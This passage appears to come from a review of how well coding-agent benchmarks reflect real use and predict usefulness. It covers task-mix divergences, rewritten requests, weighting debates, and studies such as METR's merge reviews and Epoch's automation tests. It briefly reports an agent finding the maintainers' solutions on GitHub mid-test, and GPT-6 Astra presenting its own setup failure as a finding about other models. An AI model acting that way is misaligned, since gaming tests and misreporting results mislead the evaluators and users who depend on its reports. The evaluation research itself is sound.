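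The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the 76,155 sessions and the 281 tasks was 0.029 bits for task type, 0.023 for the number of user messages, 0.045 for the tools available and 0.023 for the number of times the agent used them. Chance doesn't explain the shift in task type, since a random sample of 281 sessions would differ by only about 0.003 bits. Most of that shift occurred when the researchers chose the 414 drafts (0.016 bits), and the guaranteed minimum for rare types may be one reason. The quality filters barely changed the mix of types.

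Lv and colleagues report a divergence of 0.146 bits in their comparison with other benchmarks, which must be based on different categories from the 0.029-bit figure. They also report a total variation distance of 0.271 for that comparison, and two distributions that far apart must have a divergence of at least 0.05 bits, which is more than 0.029. The 0.029 bits are good evidence that filtering preserved the broad mix, but they don't rule out larger differences at a finer level of detail.

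These checks also can't show whether the remaining tasks are as hard as the originals. The researchers dropped failed or unclear sessions that left no result to check, along with many tasks that depended on private services. If the dropped work was harder than average, the scores are too high even though the task mix is right.

Rebuilding also takes a lot of data. When Lv and colleagues repeated the process on 11,638 later sessions, they got only 34 tasks. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 by 10 points on that set, a difference of about three tasks.

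### Changing the requests and keeping the tests

Researchers can change how the agent receives existing tasks instead of building new ones. In SWE-TaskFlow, Slinko and colleagues use a language model to split each SWE-Bench Pro issue into three messages. The model must keep every requirement, add none, copy technical details exactly and give the agent something it can do at each step. This worked for 700 of the 731 public tasks.

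They then added questions about how the project's code works, since developers often ask for explanations and the benchmark had no such requests. A language model wrote the questions from records of an agent solving the issue. Each answer had to be true both before and after the fix, and a script had to confirm it. The final selection has 454 questions across 255 tasks, and the other 445 tasks have none.

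The questions raised the alignment score from 59.6 to 77.8 out of 100. Most of the gain came from session length. Every question adds a message, which raised the similarity in length to the JetBrains sessions from 0.491 to 0.840. Similarity in task types rose only from 0.740 to 0.815, and requests to plan a change, review code or run a command are still missing. Slinko and colleagues consider most of these missing request types an open problem, partly because it is unclear how a program could check a plan or a review.

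To test whether the new format changed the results, they also ran four models on the 700 tasks, three times each. Splitting the issues roughly doubled the cost per task. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, by about as much as they varied between repeated runs. They ran no significance tests, so a small effect is possible. For these models, single-message tasks seem to give a fair idea of how often an agent succeeds but to greatly understate what it costs to use. However, the messages were fixed in advance, so they couldn't include the corrections real users make when an agent gets something wrong.

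*Saving SWE-bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) uses patterns from real developer interactions to rewrite issues as less specific requests, in the style of a user. Each task remains a single message, whereas SWE-TaskFlow keeps every requirement and spreads them over several messages. The two methods address different ways in which the form of a task is unrealistic, and neither changes what the agent has to build or fix.

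Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, object that Garg and colleagues change several properties of a request at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the results. The *RealSWE* benchmark varies the information in a request separately from its style. Kim, Gwon and colleagues first analyzed 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, the public collection of agent sessions. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem or the desired feature, sometimes with a minor addition such as a link. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro contained so little information.

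Cutting 381 benchmark tasks down to the information that real users provide, and rewriting them in a casual style, lowered the success rates of seven models by 4 to 8 points, with an average of 6.4. The casual language had little effect. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, although the models around it had similar scores. On bug-fix tasks, describing the correct behavior raised success by 8 points, but giving steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference.

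Some of this drop may be unfair to the models, because the tests still check for the behavior described in the original issue and can reject a reasonable guess about a detail the shorter request left out.

The requests also match only one group of users in length. They average 1,417 characters, close to the SWE-chat average of 1,427, but the first messages in the JetBrains sessions averaged 31 words.

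### Which mix is the right one?

Every way of correcting the mix requires a target, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

The case for **weights proportional to use** is that they answer the question most users have, which is how likely the system is to succeed on their next request. Gans argues that equal weights can make a system look more reliable than it is, and compares its knowledge to a bridge with one span of 2 meters and another of 8. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long one, so the average span underfoot is

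0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

Long spans represent areas where the system knows little, so the argument depends on systems being worst at the kinds of task that make up most real use. If developers train their models mainly on common tasks, systems could instead be best at those tasks, and weighting every kind of task equally would make them look less reliable than they are.

**Equal weight for each type** prevents the largest type from hiding failures in the others. *GENEB* has 30 tasks on chemical changes to the proteins that package DNA, and giving each task equal weight would let that type dominate the score just because more datasets were available for it. Weighting types equally also requires no data on real use. But the score then depends on how the builder divides tasks into types. With three equally weighted chart types, splitting bar charts into vertical and horizontal ones would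 raise their share of the score from a third to a half.

Near-duplicates in a collection can also change how models rank. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested this by listing benchmarks more than once. Models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when all benchmarks had equal weight, but only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions had less weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) also proposes calculating weights from the similarity between tasks, and notes that designers usually choose weights arbitrarily.

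People who favor weighting tasks by importance point out that counting requests gives a deleted database and a misspelled chart title equal weight as failures. One measure of importance is economic. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks with US employment and pay. Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of jobs. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, even though 88% of management work is digital and the field ranks among the highest in total pay.

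Pay is a questionable measure of importance because it gives little weight to poorly paid work such as personal care. The number of jobs in a field also doesn't show how often people in it ask AI for help. A benchmark that closely matches real use will contain almost no tasks that are rare but dangerous. For these, Slinko and colleagues suggest the simpler solution of testing them separately and reporting the results alongside the main score.

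Slinko and colleagues want benchmark weights fitted to one named group of users. Their best evidence is that the public collections of sessions differ from the JetBrains data and from each other, so a benchmark that matched their average might not match any one of them. Shayanfar and colleagues similarly advise software teams to measure the spread, novelty and centrality of their own completed changes and choose benchmark tasks that resemble them. But scores from differently weighted benchmarks aren't comparable.

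Publishing pass rates by category avoids much of that problem, because each group can then apply its own weights to the same results. Readers can also see how much the choice of weights matters. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows this for an image benchmark with three categories. It draws a triangle in which each point is a possible set of weights, colored by which model comes first. In a triangle for the chart example, system A would come first in the corner near 100% bar charts, and system B would come first everywhere else.

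## Does success on a benchmark predict usefulness?

A benchmark can predict how much an AI system will help people even if its tasks are unrealistic, and realistic tasks don't guarantee a good prediction. Suppose five systems solve 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of a set of puzzles that no programmer would ever need to solve, and programmers at a company keep 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the systems' code, respectively. The puzzle scores rank the systems in the same order as the share of code kept. Suppose a second benchmark takes its requests from the company's own logs but checks only whether the finished program starts. All five systems score 95%, so their scores don't help the company choose between them.

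A direct test of whether benchmark scores predict usefulness requires scores for several systems and an independent measure of how useful each one is, such as the share of its changes that developers keep or the time it saves them. Ideally, the same people would use every system on similar work. Otherwise, a system could look useful only because skilled developers chose it.

Few studies have tested whether success on a benchmark predicts usefulness. In January 2025, Reiter wrote in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* that he knew of no data on whether success on SWE-bench carries over to real software projects. Several groups have since collected evidence, though most of it covers few systems or few tasks.

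### How programmers' choices ranked ten models

Copilot Arena, the editor extension that offers a programmer two suggestions, comes closest to a direct test. Its makers ranked ten models by how often programmers preferred their suggestions, then compared this ranking with others. The rank correlation was 0.1 or less for most benchmarks with fixed tasks, and 0.62 for the coding questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Smaller models tended to rank higher on the fixed benchmarks than they did with programmers.

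Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion. A measured correlation of 0.1 among ten models is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7, and even a correlation of 0.62 could be due to chance. Programmers' choices between suggestions are also a limited measure of usefulness, because a programmer may pick the suggestion that looks better and delete it a minute later.

Copilot Arena attributes the different ranking to its more realistic data and tasks. Another difference is that programmers judged its suggestions, whereas automated tests judge the answers on most fixed benchmarks. EDIT-Bench takes its problems from users of the same extension but marks answers with tests, and Chi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between its scores and Chatbot Arena's coding ranking. This is weak evidence because the two projects tested different models, but it suggests that changing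 the judge can alter a ranking even when the tasks come from similar users.

### Do coding benchmarks rank systems alike?

If every coding benchmark produced the same ranking, it would hardly matter which one people consulted. Chi and colleagues compared EDIT-Bench with three other rankings. The last column below is the range of true correlations compatible with each result, calculated from the number of models:

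| Compared with | Shared models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot (coding exercises) | 17 | 0.24 | −0.27 to 0.65 |
| SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 30 | 0.11 | −0.26 to 0.45 |

All three correlations are weak, and none is clearly different from zero. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed by chance if there were no real one. For Chatbot Arena, a correlation of 0.11 among 30 models should have a p-value of about 0.56, but the paper reports 0.01, which would suggest a real correlation. For Aider Polyglot, the p-value should be about 0.35, but the paper reports 0.06.

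Disagreement between benchmarks is a problem only if they are supposed to measure the same ability. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what nine current benchmarks measure, using those in the reports that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One benchmark had too little documentation for this part of the study. Only two of the other eight came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure, and the researchers had to infer it for the rest. Seven of the eight used a pass rate as a main measure, although the abilities ranged from fixing bugs to building websites.

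Berndt and colleagues didn't compare the models' scores, but they plan to study how many separate abilities lie behind such results. The companies' own reports would be little help with this, because only two of the nine benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appear in all three reports. Even if those two ranked the models in the same order, that would be weak evidence that they measure the same ability, since two unrelated benchmarks would agree on the order of three models one time in six by chance.

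### Working code that maintainers wouldn't merge

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how well a passing score indicates useful work. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had already completed these tasks, taking 1.3 hours each on average. METR gave the same tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tested its code with the tests from the maintainers' pull requests, which the agent hadn't seen.

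The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand, and none was ready to merge. These are the faults it found:

| Fault | 11 that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
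| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for the one in the first row, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. Passing was therefore little evidence of good documentation or formatting, though four pull requests are far too few to estimate a reliable rate.

Code that isn't ready to merge can still save time. METR estimated that repairs would take an average of 26 minutes for the four passing pull requests and 42 minutes across all 15, compared with 1.3 hours to do a typical task from scratch. METR calls these estimates very rough, and real repairs could take longer because the reviewers had the maintainers' finished solutions to compare with, which a developer fixing an agent's code wouldn't have. The tasks came from an earlier METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they could use AI.

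Both projects have unusually strict standards, and METR gave a basic agent one attempt. A small company with looser standards might have accepted some of the code.

A later and larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes. They would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the tests. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them judge human-written changes and adjusted for the results. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to feedback. METR therefore regards the result as a warning against taking scores literally, rather than as proof of a basic limit on what the agents can do.

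The two studies are good evidence that a pass rate overstates how much of an agent's work people can use as it stands. They are weaker evidence about whether it predicts which agents are more useful. If maintainers rejected half of every agent's passing changes, an agent with a score of 60% would have 30% of its work merged and one with a score of 40% would have 20%, so the scores would be too high but would still rank the agents correctly. The first study can't test the ranking because it used only one model. The second found some sign that agents improved more slowly by the maintainers' standards than by the benchmark's. If so, the benchmark identifies the better agents but exaggerates the differences between them.

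Some benchmark makers have changed their scoring to include more of what maintainers care about. FrontierCode, one of the nine benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues examined, has 150 tasks written by the maintainers of open-source projects. Its score covers the quality of new tests, whether the change stays within the request and whether it follows the project's conventions. An agent that fails an essential requirement gets zero for that task.

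### Two models with similar scores

The research group Epoch AI measured a different outcome, whether AI could do its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which they graded by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered 11 tasks and six models.

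In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, would have predicted this near tie at work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions of both models and four other models on work done by Epoch's staff. None of the six did the work to an acceptable standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

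The tie in October is only weak evidence that the index predicts usefulness, because the test has just 11 tasks. If they count equally, a single task can change a model's average by up to 9 points, so a slightly different choice of tasks could have separated the two leaders. The tasks also come from one research group's work, which is a narrow sample of what people do.

Epoch's scores also depend on which tasks it keeps. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that AI can do keeps the test difficult, but the scores then understate how much of Epoch's work AI can take over.

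The best model also depends on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although Kan and colleagues considered it bad at software engineering. They described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. A bank and a software company could therefore have good reasons to choose different models. A benchmark can predict usefulness only for particular users and kinds of work.

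### Do good systems do well at everything?

The task mix may well matter less than the earlier comparisons imply. Benchmark scores tend to rise together because newer and larger models are usually better at most things. A company that wants help with documentation might therefore choose a good model using a benchmark made up entirely of bug fixes, just as an employer might learn something about a job applicant from a school exam on unrelated subjects.

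This argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that each system's pass rate on a kind of task is the sum of its general ability and a separate talent for that kind. Let the talents be unrelated to each other and to general ability, and let them vary equally for every kind of task. Across many systems, the correlation between the benchmark score and the score with a realistic mix is then

correlation = (G + Σpᵢqᵢ) / √[(G + Σpᵢ²)(G + Σqᵢ²)]

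where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of task kind i in real use and in the benchmark. G is the variance of general ability divided by the variance of a single talent, so a high G means that the systems differ mostly in general ability. For the earlier chart example, in which bar charts make up 25% of public code but 80% of the benchmark, the results are:

| G | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
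| 4 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.55 |

Although the benchmark's mix of tasks is very unrealistic, its scores predict scores on a realistic mix very well when systems differ mainly in general ability. They predict them much less well when systems have similar general ability, as the leading models usually do. A benchmark with an unrealistic mix may therefore be reliable for comparing an old model with a new one but not for comparing the two best current models.

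Several findings support the argument that success on a benchmark predicts usefulness. In EDIT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 came first in three of the four categories of edit. Brand and Burnham (2026), in an Epoch AI report on benchmarks of economically valuable work, expect progress on them to correlate with economic usefulness, but say the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs.

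Other findings suggest that general ability isn't the whole explanation. Epoch AI (2025) identified a second factor behind benchmark scores and named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which are relatively strong at agent tasks and weak at mathematics and images. Lee's figures from a year later show a similar split. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. A programmer choosing between them by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

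The weak correlations for EDIT-Bench and Copilot Arena also count against a dominant general ability, though less than they seem to, because random error in any of the scores makes a correlation look weaker than it is. In one comparison, seven models all scored between 53% and 65% on EDIT-Bench, so small chance differences could easily reorder most of them.

Companies can also weaken the link between scores and general ability by training models on tasks very like those in a benchmark, which can raise scores without much improvement elsewhere. Hong and colleagues compare some AI training to teaching a high school student to the SAT, a US college admission test. An agent may also find the answers during the test. In several runs of METR's August 2025 study, the agent found the maintainers' solutions on GitHub, and METR had to exclude those runs.

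### What comes between a score and a benefit

Jarmak gives three conditions for treating a passing score as evidence of ability. The benchmark has to match the intended work, the system can't have seen the solution, and the marking has to reject wrong answers. A realistic task mix helps meet only the first condition.

Scoring can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change. Such a test may reject a different solution that works equally well. SWE-bench can therefore pass code that maintainers would refuse and fail code that they might accept. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the benchmark "Flawed".

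**Checking the work** takes time that a pass rate doesn't include. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The mistake would be quick to fix, but noticing it would require reading the setup as well as the conclusions. A system that makes obvious mistakes can be much more useful than one with the same success rate whose mistakes look plausible.

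Usefulness also depends on how long the user has to wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on a computer screen. Astra scored 72.6% to Sol's 65.7%, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. The shorter time may matter more than the higher score to someone who needs the result before a meeting, but it doesn't matter to someone who leaves the agent running overnight.

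Vague requests can change rankings as well as lower scores, because they affect some systems more than others. Models did worse on RealSWE's shortened requests. In EDIT-Bench, the problems that most models failed had instructions just over a fifth of the usual length, and the models had to work out from the code what the user wanted. A benchmark with complete instructions doesn't test that ability.

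Finally, people use a model through software that decides what information it gets. Chi and colleagues gave seven models the same EDIT-Bench problems with different amounts of context. GLM-4.6 solved 56% when its input showed which code the user had highlighted, tying for second place. When the researchers added the position of the user's cursor, it solved only 45% and came last. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 53% to 56%. A company that chose GLM-4.6 because of its first score could get worse results than it expected if its code editor also sent the cursor position. More broadly, Jarmak's review of research on coding agents reports that many apparent failures of the model begin elsewhere in the system.

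These factors make prediction less reliable when they affect systems differently, as the cursor position did, because they can then reverse the ranking. A factor that reduces every system's benefit by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged.

### The task mix on its own

None of these studies isolates the effect of the task mix. METR used the same tasks but changed how the results were judged. Copilot Arena differs from fixed benchmarks in its tasks, users and way of judging, so its different ranking can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

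Copilot Arena suggests that a benchmark's mix of tasks has some effect on how well it predicts usefulness. It found that programmers' preferences among models varied considerably with the kind of task but were fairly consistent across programming languages. If that holds elsewhere, editing benchmarks' lack of documentation and maintenance tasks is a more serious fault than their heavy use of Python.

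Reiter describes a 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues in which 26 engineers used GitHub Copilot on real projects and kept detailed logs. They saved about a third of their time on the tasks they used it for, though Reiter suspects that this figure is too high because people may work differently when they know they are being studied. The savings were largest for documentation and smallest for debugging and refactoring. A benchmark of bug fixes would therefore have left out documentation and tested Copilot on some of the work where it helped least. But the study covered only one tool, so it can't show whether a benchmark with a better mix of tasks would have ranked several tools more accurately.

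A study could test this using results that many benchmarks already have. Researchers would weight each system's pass rates on different kinds of task in two ways, once by the benchmark's own mix of tasks and once by a mix measured in field data. Both scores would use the same tasks, tests and surrounding software. The researchers would then randomly assign the systems to developers for their ordinary work, record how much time each system saved, and see which score better predicted the savings.

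The difficult part is getting enough systems. With only ten, a measured correlation of 0.7 between score and savings would be compatible with a true value from 0.13 to 0.92. Some of the systems would also need to have similar general ability, because the order of such systems is most likely to depend on the mix of tasks.
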